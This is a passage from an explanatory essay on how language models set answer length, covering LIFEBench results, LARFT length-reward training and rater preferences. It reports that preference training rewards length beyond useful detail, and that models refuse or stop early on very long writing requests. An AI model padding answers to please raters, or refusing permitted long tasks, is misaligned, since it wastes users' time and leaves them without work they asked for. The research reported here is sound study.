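Users and developers can also change the length of answers. On a help page, OpenAI lists limits on output tokens, settings for reasoning and verbosity, clear instructions, examples, and sequences that end the answer when they appear. A token limit cuts the text off once it is reached, so it can leave an answer incomplete without making it more concise. A verbosity setting or a request for brevity should instead lead the model to write a shorter answer.

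Separate settings for reasoning and verbosity reduce the concern that short answers harm accuracy, because a reasoning model can work through a problem before writing the answer the user sees. Unlike a one-line answer from a model tuned on bare labels, a one-line answer from a reasoning model doesn't mean that it skipped the working.

### Can models meet a requested length?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 models on 360 requests in English and Chinese. They combined each request with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and asked for exactly, at most or at least that length. For exact lengths, with $d$ as the proportional error, the score is

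$$100\,e^{5d} \;\text{ if } d < 0, \qquad 100\,e^{-2d} \;\text{ if } d \ge 0$$

An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, one that is 10% too long scores 82, and one of half the requested length scores 8. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an average of 75.4, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. These scores make the errors look larger than they are, since a model that consistently falls 10% short scores only about 60. Still, GPT-4o missed the requested length by 31% on average, which most people would notice.

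The models did much worse at long lengths, and none consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, they stopped early or refused more than 10% of the time on average. In a further test, the team asked for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as the model's stated maximum allowed. Even in the longest tenth of their outputs, only seven models met the target.

Part of the difficulty is that models don't count their words accurately. When the team asked for a word count at the end of each answer, GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to repeat the number it had been given, however many words it had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, could draft an answer, count the words and revise it, but this helped only with short texts. Supervised training on long answers helped with long texts. At 8,192 words, the two LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points above their base models.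 All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

A group including some of the same researchers then tried to train models directly to meet a stated length. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 8,732 requests with stated lengths of 10 to 4,000 words and a reward that falls in proportion to the error in length. The full method also trains the model to count the words in its own earlier outputs. The table gives scores on LIFEBench, excluding the longest requests.

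| Model | Original | Supervised training | Reward for length | Reward and counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Supervised training made all four models worse on this test. It improved their control of length in long texts but made it much worse in short ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long answers accounted for most of the loss, and that supervised data contain no examples of answers with the wrong length. But LongWriter's supervised training left control of short answers almost unchanged, perhaps because most of its examples were ordinary chat data.

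Training on counting alone hardly changed the scores, but it made later training with the length reward more effective. The team also found that they could estimate the length of Qwen2.5-7B's answer from its internal activity at the first token. The model therefore seems to have some plan for length from the start, even though it writes one token at a time. However, the estimate may partly reflect a length stated in the request.

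The drops in general ability were mostly small, but the paper understates one of them. It reports a largest drop of 2.02 points across three tests, yet its own results show Llama-3.1-8B falling from 82.5% to 74.5% on school mathematics. Overall, these experiments suggest that a direct reward can greatly improve length control in small models and that their poor control is not a fixed limit.

### Do long defaults serve users or please raters?

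The best argument for fuller answers is that people often don't know what to ask for. If a user asks an assistant to add type annotations to code that also contains a likely bug, OpenAI's spec says the assistant should mention the bug in a chat but not in output meant for a program. That mention may be more useful to the user than the annotations. A reader can also skip surplus text but can't recover what the assistant left out, and LIFEBench penalises long answers less than short ones for a similar reason. In the experiment that trained a model on the longest Alpaca examples, people told to ignore length still preferred that model.

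However, Singhal and colleagues made their WebGPT model's answers much shorter and the judges preferred them almost as often, so even the judges saw little value in much of what training had added. The AlpacaEval length correction also suggests that people value length less than the model judge does. Removing the effect of length seems to have made the ranking agree more with people's votes, when it should have agreed less if people valued length as much as the judge did.

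Votes are an imperfect guide to what serves users. Someone comparing two answers for a minute may be impressed by thoroughness, but someone who reads dozens of answers a day has to spend more time reading them. Longer answers also cost more and take longer to arrive on OpenAI's paid service for developers. Raters and users probably agree about answers that omit something necessary, but disagree more about repetitive ones.

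Measuring needless length in deployed assistants would help to settle this, but it is harder than measuring requested length because someone has to decide how much each request needed. The evidence so far supports a mixed view, in which preference training rewards useful detail but often continues to reward length after the useful detail has run out.

### Tracing a default length to its cause

Anyone can measure how long a deployed assistant's answers are, but they can't tell the cause from the length alone. An average of 230 tokens could come from training on supervised answers of about that length. It could also come from preference training that lengthened a supervised model's answers from an average of 100 tokens, as in the WebGPT experiment, or from a hidden instruction that the company adds to each conversation. Short answers could likewise come from task data, a length penalty, a verbosity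 setting or a deliberate change of style.

Comparing two companies' assistants doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in all of these respects at once. Asking an assistant for a different length shows how easily the default changes, but not how it arose. To find that out, the developer would have to publish the training data, or release the model as it stood after each stage so that others could give every version the same requests.

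Zhang and colleagues found that refusals to write very long texts occur in a base model as well as in assistants. They concluded that pre-training was partly responsible for these refusals, which might otherwise be attributed to safety training alone.
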